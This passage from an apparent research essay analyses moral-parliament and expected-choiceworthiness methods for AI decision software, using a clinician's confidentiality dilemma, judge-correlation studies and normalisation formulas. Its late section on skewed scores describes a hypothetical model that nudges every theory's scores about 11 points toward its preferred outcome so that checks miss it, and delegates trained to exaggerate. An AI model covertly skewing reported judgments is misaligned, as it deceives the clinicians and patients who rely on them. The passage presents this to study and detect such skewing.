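Using more theories doesn't reduce the effect of leakage. If every answer has 20% leakage, the default view has a weight of 0.20 whether the procedure uses three theories or thirty.

Answers also contain errors unrelated to the default view, such as a misjudged risk to the partner, and some of these do cancel. If the three answers have independent errors of equal size, the error in the weighted sum is √(0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20²), or about 0.60, of the error in a single answer. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the fraction is √(0.365 + 0.635ρ). When one misreading of the case affects every answer in the same way, ρ is 1 and the errors don't cancel.

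No study has measured ρ for answers from different ethical theories, but several have measured it for models that act as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. The study closest to a single model answering for many theories is *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026), which gave each of three open models 31 personas and asked which of two stories was more similar to a third. Eighteen personas had a professional approach, such as feminist or postcolonial criticism, and thirteen were laypeople, such as a taxi driver.

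According to a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, n judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges.

| Study | Judges | Error correlation | Worth this many independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
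| Upravitelev and colleagues | 18 professional personas | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Upravitelev and colleagues | 13 lay personas | 0.46 | 2.0 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column apply Kish's formula to the published correlations. With a correlation of 0.39, the error in the clinician's sum would be 0.78 of a single answer's error, instead of 0.60 with independent errors. Adding more theories would help only a little. Even with an unlimited number of theories of equal credence, the error would never fall below √0.39, or about 0.62, which is slightly worse than the clinician's three theories with independent errors.

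Rewording the prompt doesn't seem to help much either. Kohli found almost the same correlation with reworded prompts and reversed labels, and a higher correlation of 0.46 when the models reasoned step by step. That is a problem for delegates, who are supposed to argue before they score. In *SLMJury* (2026), the accuracy of the best small judge models varied by only 0.08 and 0.55 percentage points across six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one. This consistency is useful for judging whether a solution is correct, but it suggests that a persona can change a model's tone without adding a second opinion.

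These judging tasks have one right answer for every judge, whereas each theory has its own right answer. Errors might therefore be less correlated across theories, since a model's mistake about the duty of confidentiality needn't affect its care-ethical answer. Or they might be more correlated, because the same model would describe the patient and the danger each time.

### Agreement between theories

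When several theories recommend the same option, their agreement is usually reassuring, because the clinician doesn't have to know which theory is right. It is much less reassuring when one model gives the answers for all of them. At 55% leakage, all three of the clinician's theories would appear to rank silence first, although only the duty of confidentiality really does. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if they had been independent.

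The model prefers silence by default, so a utilitarian answer in favour of silence could be leakage, while one in favour of telling now can't be. It is therefore useful to ask for the model's default view first and to be more sceptical when the theories agree on that view. A later section discusses whether agreement should also change the credences.

### Using separate models

One remedy is to use a different model for each theory. Suppose every answer still has 20% leakage, but the utilitarian answer comes from a model whose default scores are 100 for telling now, 20 for the deadline and 0 for silence. The deadline then wins again, by 55.6 to 49.4, because the two models' defaults bias the scores in opposite directions.

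This works only if the models' defaults differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that guessing would produce. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that top models from different companies were about as correlated as three of Google's Gemini models were with each other. Moral questions may produce more variety, since Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 had quite different defaults in Philosophy Bench.

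Mixing strong and weak models does add independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six top ones, the panel's effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three of the top models. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did best. In a parliament, whichever theory had the weak model as its delegate would get worse arguments and less accurate scores. Having every model answer for every theory avoids this, but it takes nine answers instead of three and doesn't remove whatever the models' defaults have in common.

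### Checking against expert answers

A clinic could also estimate leakage by asking experts in each theory to score some cases as anchors. In the uneven example, the model's care-ethical score for the deadline is 52, the expert's is 100 and the model's default is 20. The leakage is (100 − 52) / (100 − 20), or 60%. This doesn't work for cases where the expert's score equals the default, because the denominator is 0.

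With an estimate of λ, software could subtract λ times the default score and divide by 1 − λ. This recovers the 100, but at 60% leakage it also multiplies any random error in the score by 2.5. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) aims for a similar correction inside the model. It starts from the premise that training models to be helpful assistants pulls them back from assigned personas. It proposes controlling the strength of a model's standing instructions through contrastive decoding, a family of techniques that amplify the difference between two sets of predictions.

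The main expense is collecting the anchors. The methods that Hossain and colleagues tested needed about 100 trusted labels. Scoring 100 cases with three options each under three theories would require 900 expert scores. Care ethicists could also disagree about the clinician's third row, in which case the leakage estimate would depend on which of them the clinic had hired.

### Discounting weak delegates

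Giving less weight to a theory that the model represents badly takes less work. Suppose the clinic has found leakage of 10% for two theories and 60% for care ethics. It could leave the care row as it is, discount every theory in proportion to its leakage, drop care ethics, or have an expert fill in the care row.

| Treatment of the care row | Weight of care ethics | A: tell now | B: deadline | C: silence | Choice |
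|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.20 | 40.5 | 52.05 | 56.7 | C |
| Discount by leakage | 0.10 | 45.6 | 52.1 | 53.0 | C |
| Drop it | 0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.4 | B |
| Use the expert's scores | 0.20 | 40.5 | 61.65 | 52.5 | B |

Discounting halves the influence of care ethics and still leads to silence. Dropping care ethics leads to the deadline, but only because of the leakage in the other two rows. If those were perfectly faithful, telling now would score 56.25 and the deadline 55.6. The clinician still has a credence of 0.20 in care ethics, but the software acts as if it were 0.10 after discounting and 0 after dropping. It does this because the model is bad at arguing from care ethics, even though nobody has made an argument against the theory.

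Giving less weight to unreliable members makes sense for a panel of judges, because they all answer the same question and a good judge can make up for a bad one. Delegates for different ethical theories are supposed to give different answers, so a utilitarian delegate can't make up for a bad care delegate. Even for judges the gains are small. When Kohli weighted the nine models by their accuracy, the panel's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 72.2%.

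Scoring delegates' answers against a benchmark can also penalise the wrong delegates. The five least accurate personas that Upravitelev and colleagues tested were all professionals, including the feminist critic, the postcolonial critic and the psychoanalyst. The researchers note that the feminist readings may have been valid but missing from the benchmark's answers. Yet the professionals' majority vote was right 76.0% of the time and the laypeople's 75.3%, a small difference that would be expected if the professionals' errors were less correlated. The researchers also picked the eight personas that did best together on 200 practice items. This group scored 82.0% on those items but 70.5% on new ones, where all the personas together scored 70.25%.

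A better use of the fidelity estimate is to keep the credence in care ethics and work out which scores in its missing row would change the decision. If the other two rows are faithful, the deadline wins as long as care ethics scores it more than 2.5 points above telling now and no more than 47.5 points below silence. An expert could make both comparisons for the clinician's case without scoring anything else.

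## Can scores from different theories be put on one scale?

Even if an expert filled in the care-ethics row perfectly, the clinician couldn't add it to the utilitarian row without knowing how many utilitarian points one care-ethical point is worth. This is the problem of intertheoretic comparison, which means comparing how much is at stake according to different theories. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with killing one person to save fifty. A rights-based theory counts the killing as wrong and utilitarianism counts refusing as wrong, but it isn't obvious under which theory the choice has higher stakes.

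For MEC, only the size of the differences between a theory's scores matters. Adding 50 to all the utilitarian scores raises every option's sum by 22.5 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Dividing the utilitarian scores by five cuts utilitarianism's influence to a fifth, which was enough earlier to switch MEC's choice from the deadline to silence.

### The prompt picks a scale

A developer who asks a model to score the options "from 0 to 1" under each theory has already answered the question, usually without an argument. If the best option on every theory gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then every theory has the same amount at stake in every decision. The clinician's table makes this assumption on a scale of 0 to 100, and the deadline's 64.5 depends on it. Other prompts make other assumptions:

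| What the prompt asks for | What adding the scores then assumes |
|---|---|
| 1 for the best option and 0 for the worst | Every theory has the same amount at stake in this case |
| A score from 0 to 1, with no further explanation | The model means the same thing by 0.7 under every theory |
| 100 points divided among the options | Every theory has the same total to hand out |
| Scores in the theory's own units | One unit of each theory is worth one unit of every other |

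An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows that the method of combining scores can change which option wins. Two theories have a credence of 0.5 each. One scores three options 10, 9 and 0, and the other scores them 0, 90 and 100. Weighting the original scores by credence and adding them gives 5, 49.5 and 50, so the last option wins. Rescaling both theories to run from 0 to 10 first gives 5, 9 and 5, so the middle option wins. With Borda scores, all three options tie.

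### Numbers, rankings and gaps

The difficulty depends on what a theory provides. Some theories give numerical scores but share no unit with other theories. For example, total utilitarianism scores a population by the sum of its well-being, and average utilitarianism by the average per person. MacAskill and colleagues consider scaling the two to match for worlds with only one inhabitant. Total utilitarianism then determines the answer to almost every real question about population, because the stakes it assigns grow with the number of people, and billions exist. If the two match for worlds with 10^100 inhabitants instead, average utilitarianism determines almost all of the answers.

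Two theories that value the same thing can still be hard to put on one scale. In another of their examples, saving a second life adds 9 units according to utilitarianism. A version of prioritarianism that takes square roots of well-being values the same gain at √73 − √64, or about 0.5, so one prioritarian unit would be worth about 18 utilitarian ones. But the rate depends on how well off the person already is. If the 9 units went to someone starting from 0, prioritarianism would value them at √9 = 3, and the rate would be 3 to 1.

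Other theories, probably including Kant's, only rank the options. Theories designed to match common sense may do the same, because scores are defined by choices between gambles, and common-sense intuitions about risk sometimes conflict with the standard axioms for those choices.

Finally, a theory may hold that two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A care ethicist could think this about telling the partner now, which betrays the patient, and keeping silent, which abandons the partner. A model that has to return numbers might well score both 50, and the software would record them as equally good.

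### Three ways to normalise

Normalisation rescales each theory's scores so that they can be added. Three methods have had serious defenders. In the formulas, s(x) is a theory's original score for option x, and the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

- Range: 100 × (s(x) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)
- Variance: (s(x) − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores
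- Fixed sum: 100 × s(x) / sum of the scores, where no score may be negative

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed the range method in 2000. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) argues for normalizing by variance. *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) proposes a fixed-sum method.

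Here are the clinician's credence-weighted sums with the original duty of confidentiality and with the strict version, which scores silence 100 and the other two options 0.

| | A: tell now | B: deadline | C: silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original duty, range | 45 | 64.5 | 48 | B |
| Original duty, variance | −0.18 | 0.29 | −0.11 | B |
| Original duty, fixed sum | 28.1 | 40.7 | 31.2 | B |
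| Strict duty, range | 45 | 47 | 48 | C |
| Strict duty, variance | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.04 | B |
| Strict duty, fixed sum | 28.1 | 29.0 | 42.9 | C |

With three options, the standard deviation is always between 41% and 47% of the range, so the range and variance methods can't differ by much within one case. They give different results for the strict duty only because the sums are so close. The methods can differ much more when theories score many options.

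**Range.** Lockhart defended giving every theory the same range of scores as fair competition, like giving every voter one vote. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance between the average option and the best one. He added that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so if little is at stake according to a theory, its scores should show that. MacAskill and colleagues accept this for theories that are comparable. Where there is no fact about which theory has more at stake, they think it makes sense to aim for "equal say", meaning that theories with equal credence should have equal influence.

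By that standard, the range method does badly when applied to all the decisions a person might face. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie has 0.99 credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. She has 0.01 credence in an absolutist theory that treats almost every option as either forbidden or permitted. Giving both theories equal ranges makes a lie as wrong on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. The method therefore implies that Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

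Applying the method to one decision at a time avoids this result, because lying then gets 0.99 and honesty 0.01. But it also makes the stakes of a white lie and a massacre equally high on every theory. It can produce cycles too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example in which a theory with 0.4 credence ranks three options C, B, A from best to worst, and two theories with 0.3 credence each rank them A, C, B and B, A, C. When only two options are available, any method applied to one decision at a time gives the option each theory ranks higher the same lead, so the option with more credence behind it wins. B beats A with 0.7, C beats B with 0.7, and A beats C with 0.6. Variance normalisation has the same defect if it is applied to one decision at a time.

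**Variance.** One of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' two arguments for their variance method represents a theory's scores as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. Theories that are indifferent between all options lie on a line and have no influence on a decision. The further a theory is from that line, the more influence it has. The distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. This depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest gap in any one coordinate, the argument supports the range method.

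The other argument is based on voting power. It considers how much a tiny amount of extra credence in a theory would improve decisions by that theory's own standard, when we don't know how the rest of the credence is divided. This gain is the same for every theory only if the variances of their scores are equal. If we count only how often the extra credence changes the decision, the argument supports a different measure of spread, the average gap between two options' scores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only measure that both arguments support.

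They want the variance to cover all the decisions a person might face, which is hard to calculate, but they say they are describing what makes a decision correct, not a method for making one. A language model still makes a rough version feasible. A clinic could have the model score a few hundred past cases under each theory, then divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation. The choice of cases would matter. If many of them raised only trivial questions of confidentiality, a theory based on that duty would have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it would inflate the theory's scores in serious cases.

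**Fixed sum.** Leicht compares his method to a parliament in which each theory gets the same number of votes to divide among the options. Unlike the range method, his method can represent low stakes within a single decision. His example is a choice between a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each and a hundred people with 101 units each. Out of 100 points, total utilitarianism gives the larger world 99.99 and the smaller one 0.01. Average utilitarianism gives them 49.75 and 50.25, so it has almost no influence on the choice.

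The weakness of the fixed-sum method is that its result depends on where a theory's zero is. Suppose the utilitarian scores are 200, 160 and 100 instead of 100, 60 and 0. The gaps are the same, so the utilitarian preferences are as strong as before. But the method now gives silence 41.0 and the deadline 39.4, so the clinician keeps silent. Leicht says that when a theory has no natural zero, the choice of zero can express how much is at stake, and he thinks such theories are rare. But when a model writes the scores, the zero may depend only on the wording of the prompt.

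The method also favours theories that permit only one option, which is why silence wins so easily with the strict duty. Leicht thinks this is reasonable, because a theory that strongly favours one option is less indifferent about the outcome than one that permits several. The strict duty rules out two of the clinician's three options, so it seems fair to give it more influence than the original duty. But it gets that influence only because it permits fewer options, even if the clinician finds it no more plausible.

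### Theories that hardly care

Suppose the infection is mild and easy to cure, so the options are almost equally good according to the utilitarian theory. The model scores them 50, 52 and 49 out of 100, and the other two rows stay the same. Without normalisation, silence gets 70.05 and the deadline gets 60.9, which is sensible because the decision is now mostly between confidentiality and care.

Range normalisation turns the utilitarian scores of 50, 52 and 49 into 33, 100 and 0, which gives the theory as much influence as when its scores were 100, 60 and 0. The deadline then wins by 82.5 to 48. If the model had given the deadline 49 and silence 52, silence would win by 93 to 37.5. In the test of evaluators for the Automated Moral Parliament, even the best model's typical error was about 22 points, so a three-point gap could easily be noise.

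Variance normalisation within the case has the same problem. The fixed-sum method does better because it leaves the three scores almost equal, so silence wins by 45.8 to 39.3. But if the model scores the same tiny differences as 1, 3 and 0, the deadline wins by 57.5 to 31.2.

All the methods that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss make an exception for a theory that ranks every option exactly equal, because rescaling its scores would mean dividing by zero. So a theory with scores of 50, 50 and 50 has no influence, while one with 50, 50 and 51 has full influence. To reduce this problem, software could ask the model the same question several times and treat a theory as indifferent if its scores vary more between repetitions than between options. Rescaling by a standard deviation taken from many cases would also help, because a one-point difference would be small compared with the usual spread.

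### Options nobody would choose

Suppose someone adds a fourth option, D, in which the clinician falsely tells the patient that he isn't infectious. The utilitarian theory scores it −200 because the patient would stop taking precautions. The duty of confidentiality scores it 100 because the partner learns nothing, and care ethics scores it 0.

Range normalisation changes the utilitarian scores to 100 for telling now, 86.7 for the deadline, 66.7 for silence and 0 for the lie. The sums are then 45, 76.5, 78 and 35. Silence now beats the deadline, although nobody has changed their mind about either and nobody would choose the lie. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition from Arrow's theorem that a third option shouldn't affect how two others rank against each other. Variance normalisation also switches to silence. The fixed-sum method still ranks the deadline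 first, by 34.5 to 33.7, after adding 200 to the utilitarian scores to remove the negative number.

Newberry and Ord mention this conflict as a drawback of normalisation. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post, normalisation methods face the same kind of limit as the voting rules in that theorem. Setting the scale from a large collection of earlier cases would at least prevent an extra option in one case from changing that case's scale, but the choice of cases in the collection could still affect the result.

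A clinic that normalises within each case should therefore decide which options are realistic before it asks for any scores. Language models can easily produce long lists of options, and a single terrible one can shrink the gap between the sensible ones' normalised scores.

### A tiny credence with enormous stakes

Without normalisation, a theory with any credence above zero can decide the outcome if its scores are large enough. Suppose the clinician gives 0.01 credence to a theory on which every later infection in the chain counts as a killing by the clinician, and reduces the other credences in proportion. Before counting the new theory, the sum is 63.855 for the deadline and 44.55 for telling now. If the deadline and silence both score 0 on the new theory, telling now wins once its score on that theory exceeds (63.855 − 44.55) / 0.01, or about 1,931. With a credence of 0.001, the threshold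 is about 19,481.

This is fanaticism, which Szabo and colleagues define formally. A rule is fanatical at level k if, for any initial set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking against all the other theories. Szabo and colleagues prove that MEC is fanatical at every level, however small. So is maximin, which ignores credences and chooses the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest.

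In their example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand room. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 0.01 credence in a duty-based theory that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. Weighted by credence, the scores sum to −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right-hand room because of a theory in which it has only 0.01 credence.

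Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. For each option, the trimmed mean removes the theories with the most extreme scores, up to a total credence of k at each end, then sums the rest. It is fanatical at levels above k, but not at k or below. The highest median compares options by their credence-weighted median score and is never fanatical.

Suppose the fourth theory scores telling now 5,000. MEC then selects telling now, by 94.55 to 63.86. A trimmed mean with k = 0.1 removes the 5,000, and the deadline wins again. But trimming can also reduce the influence of a theory that isn't fanatical, such as care ethics in this case. With the clinician's original three theories and k = 0.2, it removes the 100 that care ethics gives the deadline, because that is the deadline's highest score and care ethics has a credence of exactly 0.20. Szabo and colleagues don't rescale the remaining credences,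 so the deadline drops to 44.5 and silence wins with 48.

Choosing the option with the highest median also leads to silence. The medians are 0 for telling now, 60 for the deadline and 65 for silence. The 60 comes from the utilitarian theory and the 65 from care ethics, so the decision depends on a comparison between theories that nobody has justified. Szabo and colleagues assume the scores are already comparable, so their rules don't solve that problem. They also acknowledge that a theory with more than 0.5 credence would determine the median, whatever the stakes on other theories, and suggest that a trimmed mean with a moderate k may be the best compromise.

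Most prompts limit scores to a fixed scale, which is a cruder way to prevent fanaticism. If no score can exceed 100, a theory with 0.01 credence can add at most one point to an option. The fourth theory would need a credence of about 0.16 for telling now to win. But the limit also removes real differences in stakes. Telling now would get 100 on the utilitarian theory whether the infection threatened one partner or could start an epidemic. Szabo and colleagues object that such differences can't simply be normalised away, and give the example of international law, which prohibits torture whatever the consequences.

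### Prohibitions and incomparable options

An absolute prohibition seems to need a score of minus infinity, because no benefit can outweigh it. If the clinician has 0.01 credence in the strict duty of confidentiality, telling now and setting a deadline both have a sum of minus infinity, and silence ranks first as long as its scores under the other theories are finite, however low. A credence of 0.000001 would have the same effect. If the clinician also has a tiny credence in a theory that absolutely forbids leaving anyone in danger, all three sums are minus infinity and MEC can't rank the options.

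Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid infinite scores by considering a nearly absolutist theory, on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. Even at a credence of 0.000001, this theory determines what MEC recommends, because a lie would still need to do as much good as saving about 10^94 lives, far more than is at stake in any real decision. Leicht gives a forbidden option 0 points and a permitted one all the points. He argues that wanting a larger gap than other theories get is a tactical preference about the outcome, which the procedure should ignore. A defender of absolute duties could reply that this turns a prohibition into a strong preference that other theories can outweigh. That seems right, but if other theories can never outweigh a prohibition, a tiny credence in it decides the case.

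Incomparability can spread in a similar way. Suppose the clinician has 0.01 credence in a theory that holds that telling now and silence are incomparable. The theory gives MEC no scores to add for them, so neither option has a well-defined sum. If the theory holds that most options are incomparable, MEC can't compare most options either, even though the clinician almost entirely rejects the theory. Newberry and Ord call this infectious incomparability.

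Nihilism, the view that nothing is right or wrong, raises a related problem. The philosopher Jacob Ross argued in 2006 that a rational person may set nihilism aside when deciding what to do, on the principle that one should choose x over y if some theories favour x and none favour y. MacAskill replies in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that this principle leads to cycles. For example, three theories might each compare only two of the clinician's options. One ranks telling now above the deadline, another ranks the deadline above silence, and the last ranks silence above telling now. No theory opposes any of these rankings, so under the principle the clinician should choose each option over one of the others. MacAskill concludes that both nihilism and incomparability are serious problems for approaches like MEC.

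A gap in a theory's ranking sometimes matters less than the formal result suggests. Suppose care ethics ranks the deadline first but gives no way to compare telling now with silence. The clinician could try every score from 0 to 100 for those two options and see whether the decision changes. The deadline wins unless care ethics scores telling now above 97.5, so the gap makes almost no difference here. If care ethics instead gave no way to compare the deadline with either of the others, trying different scores would change the decision, and the clinician would have to settle the matter some other way.

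### Comparing some theories but not others

One response is to set the exchange rate using a part of morality on which the two theories agree, if there is one. Susan's two theories about the chimpanzee, for example, agree on the value of human welfare. The utilitarian theory and care ethics might agree on how bad an infection is for a stranger to whom the clinician owes only ordinary concern. A clinic could have a model score that case under both theories, then rescale one theory's scores so that the two scores for the case match.

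Basing the exchange rate on a value that the theories agree on is better than using a statistical formula when the method works, because the rate then depends on what the theories claim. But this method also preserves differences in stakes, including fanatical ones. The near-absolutist theory about lying agrees with utilitarianism on the value of saving lives, and the exchange rate based on that agreement makes the near-absolutist theory dominate. The method also doesn't work for prioritarianism, where the rate depends on the person.

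An exact exchange rate may not be necessary, though. With the clinician's scores, one can calculate how much a theory's points could be worth relative to those of the other two before the decision changes:

| Theory | The deadline wins if one of its points is worth |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | between 0.39 and 2.08 points on the others |
| Duty of confidentiality | less than 1.94 points on the others |
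| Care ethics | more than 0.025 points on the others |

These limits apply when one theory changes at a time. If the utilitarian theory counts for twice as much as the table assumes, the clinician should still set a deadline. So someone who thinks the theories are only roughly comparable can often still use MEC. Software can calculate such limits for every case to show which comparison matters most.

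### Falling back on rankings or declining

The Borda count needs no exchange rate, but it can turn a tiny gap between two scores into a full place in the ranking. Tarsney (2019) objects more fundamentally that it implicitly turns rankings into numbers. He also doubts that weighting the options by a natural measure can stop the result from depending on how they are divided up. He proposes comparing options head to head and keeping every option that no other defeats in a particularly strong sense. In the clinician's case, only the deadline would remain, since it beats both of the others. In a three-way cycle, all three options would remain, so the clinician would still have to choose.

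Combining theories that only rank the options with theories that score them also requires deciding how to turn ranks into scores. Leicht spaces the ranks equally, gives the worst option 0 and then applies the fixed sum. He acknowledges that a ranking theory then always counts as having high stakes, while a scoring theory may not. He suggests lowering the credence in ranking theories if this seems unfair, but a theory isn't less plausible because its rankings are hard to add to other theories' scores.

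The other possibility is not to combine the theories at all. The philosopher James Hudson wrote in 1989 that theories' units cannot be compared and that hedging is therefore impossible. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that one should follow the theory most likely to be right, which for the clinician means telling the partner now. Ross argued instead that comparisons between theories must be possible, because otherwise there would be no rational basis for choosing among most of our options. MacAskill and colleagues think all three overlook the option of using different rules for different kinds of theories.

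If software in a clinic finds no answer and only reports this, the partner stays uninformed until someone acts, just as if the clinician had chosen silence. Referring the case to a person, along with the comparison that decides it, would be more useful. In the clinician's case, that person could be asked whether, on the utilitarian theory, the danger to the partner matters less than 0.39 times as much as the table assumes.

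## What happens when scores or arguments are skewed to win?

Putting the theories' scores on one scale doesn't help if delegates don't report them sincerely. Under the strict duty of confidentiality, the clinician's three options score 0, 0 and 100. A delegate for the ordinary duty, under which the deadline scores 50, could report the same numbers to make silence win. Software that receives only the numbers can't distinguish this exaggerated report from a sincere one.

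Skewing an answer means aiming at a result, whereas leakage pulls an answer towards the model's default view whatever the consequences. A delegate rewarded for winning could exaggerate its own theory's scores. A model that speaks for every theory and prefers one outcome could skew all the scores slightly towards it. A person who sets up the procedure could also choose theories, wording or options to produce a particular result, even if every answer is sincere.

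### A delegate that plays to win

A developer could create such a delegate without meaning to, by training delegates on whether their favourite option was chosen. In the clinician's case, the results would be:

| Reports | A: tell now | B: deadline | C: silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC, all sincere | 45 | 64.5 | 48 | B |
| MEC, confidentiality reports 0, 0, 100 | 45 | 47 | 48 | C |
| MEC, utilitarian also reports 100, 100, 0 | 45 | 65 | 48 | B |
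| Borda count, all sincere | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | B |
| Borda count, confidentiality ranks B last | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.9 | A |

Under MEC, silence wins only if the confidentiality delegate exaggerates a lot, lowering its score for the deadline from 50 to below 3. Silence then wins by a single point.

A utilitarian delegate that expects this can overstate its support for the deadline in reply. That works better for it than exaggerating its preference for telling now. If it reported 100 for telling now and 0 for the other two options while the other delegates were sincere, silence, its worst option, would win with 48. The two false reports give the deadline 65, almost the same as the sincere 64.5, but the total no longer reflects what the delegates actually prefer.

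Under the Borda count, the confidentiality delegate's trick backfires. If it ranks the deadline last, it has to rank telling now second, which adds 0.35 to that option's score and makes it win. No delegate in this case can get a better result under the Borda count by acting alone and submitting a false ranking.

The Borda count can also be manipulated. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, then either one voter always decides the result or a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Mark Satterthwaite published a proof in 1975. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, had already proved a broader result that also covers procedures using scores. It shows that, except in trivial cases, no procedure without chance guarantees everyone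 a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

Newberry and Ord describe MEC as a vote by scores in which strategic voting isn't allowed, but a developer has to find a way to enforce that ban.

### Rules that reward honesty

Each condition of the theorem suggests a way to remove the incentive to lie. MFT lets the favourite theory decide, so its delegate has no reason to lie and the other delegates' lies have no effect. But the clinician would then be ignoring 55% of the credence. Delegates who vote by ranking also have no reason to lie when there are only two options, although whoever cut the list to two would have a lot of power.

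Choosing partly by chance can also remove the incentive to vote dishonestly, but it has drawbacks. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that if a rule based on ranked votes must give voters no reason to misreport their rankings, and must never choose an option that everyone likes less than some other option, it has to pick a voter at random and let that voter decide. For the clinician, that is the lottery that the parliament's delegates would face without a deal, and all three theories prefer the deadline to it. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that an agent that draws a new lottery at every step will eventually take a disastrous action, such as shutting down the internet forever, even if the only theory that favours it has 0.1% credence.

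Another of Gibbard's honest schemes has the delegates vote between only two options, fixed before the vote. The clinic could draw the pair at random. The deadline beats both alternatives, and silence beats telling now by 55 to 45, so the deadline would win two times out of three and silence the rest. This is better than the lottery for confidentiality and care, but worse for the utilitarian theory, which would get 40 on average instead of 57.

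The clinician's case allows a better solution because the options form a line from most to least disclosure, and each theory ranks an option lower the further it is from the theory's favourite. One can therefore start at telling now and add up the credence behind each favourite until the total passes one half. The total is 0.45 at telling now and 0.65 at the deadline, so the deadline wins. If the confidentiality delegate named a different favourite, the result could only stay the same or move further from silence. If the utilitarian delegate lied about its favourite, the result could only stay the same or move further from telling now.

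This rule has no lottery and needs only one honest answer per theory. But it ignores how strongly each theory prefers its favourite option, and a theory with more than half the credence always determines the outcome. It also fails when the options can't be ordered along a line. For example, a public health service might warn the partner anonymously, which protects the partner as fast as telling them now but preserves some of the patient's confidentiality.

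### One model behind every theory

The theorem assumes that each voter has its own preferences. If one model fills in every row, it can skew the result toward silence with much smaller changes. For example, if it lowers every theory's score for the deadline by 11 points and raises the score for silence by 11 points in the utilitarian and care rows, silence wins by 55.15 to 53.5.

An 11-point change in a score would be hard to notice, because language models' typical error was 22 to 25 points when they scored how well answers fitted an ethical theory. All three rankings are still correct, so the Borda count still selects the deadline. A disagreement between MEC and the Borda count is therefore a useful warning that scores may be skewed, though it can also have innocent causes.

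The example is hypothetical, but it shows that scores can pass a check of each theory's ranking and still be skewed. Comparing a few of the model's scores with an expert's, as a clinic might do to measure leakage, would help more, as long as the model can't tell which cases the expert has scored.

### Theories trained to compete

Ecoffet and Lehman built a system in which theories compete by voting. They trained a separate neural network for each theory in their trolley-problem grid worlds. At each step, a network could vote for or against every available action as strongly as it liked, but its votes for the whole episode came out of a fixed budget, which was the same for every theory. The system multiplied each theory's votes by the credence in that theory and carried out the action with the highest total. Over 10 million steps, each network learned to get the best result for its own theory.

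Nash voting gets its name from the Nash equilibrium its training is meant to reach, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy.

In the simplest world, an agent can divert a trolley from a group of people towards one person. The theory with the higher credence won regardless of the size of the group, although one would expect the utilitarian theory to win more often with bigger groups because it has more at stake. This happened because both networks spent their whole budget on their favourite action even when they only slightly preferred it. When an episode contained two such problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the networks saved some of their budget if the first problem was minor.

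Another world offered a compromise. The numbers show how bad each outcome is, and X is the number of people on the main track:

| Theory | Push a man onto the track | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Duty-based | −4 | −1 | 0 |

If X is large, diverting the trolley is nearly as good as pushing the man on the utilitarian view, and much less bad on the duty-based view. Yet apart from a few glitches, Nash voting never chose diverting, and the outcome was always the one preferred by the theory with slightly more credence. When Ecoffet and Lehman varied a network's opponents during training, the agent sometimes did divert the trolley, which suggests that the networks had been exploiting information they had learned about each other.

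They also tried variance voting, in which the system, rather than the networks, sets the votes. It calculates each theory's votes by applying variance normalisation to the values that the theory's network expects from each action. With this method, the agent often diverted the trolley when the credences were close, and the number of people at risk affected the result.

These experiments are fairly weak by current standards. Ecoffet and Lehman ran each variant once, and Nash voting often did not stabilize. In those cases they chose the result they judged most representative of the equilibrium.

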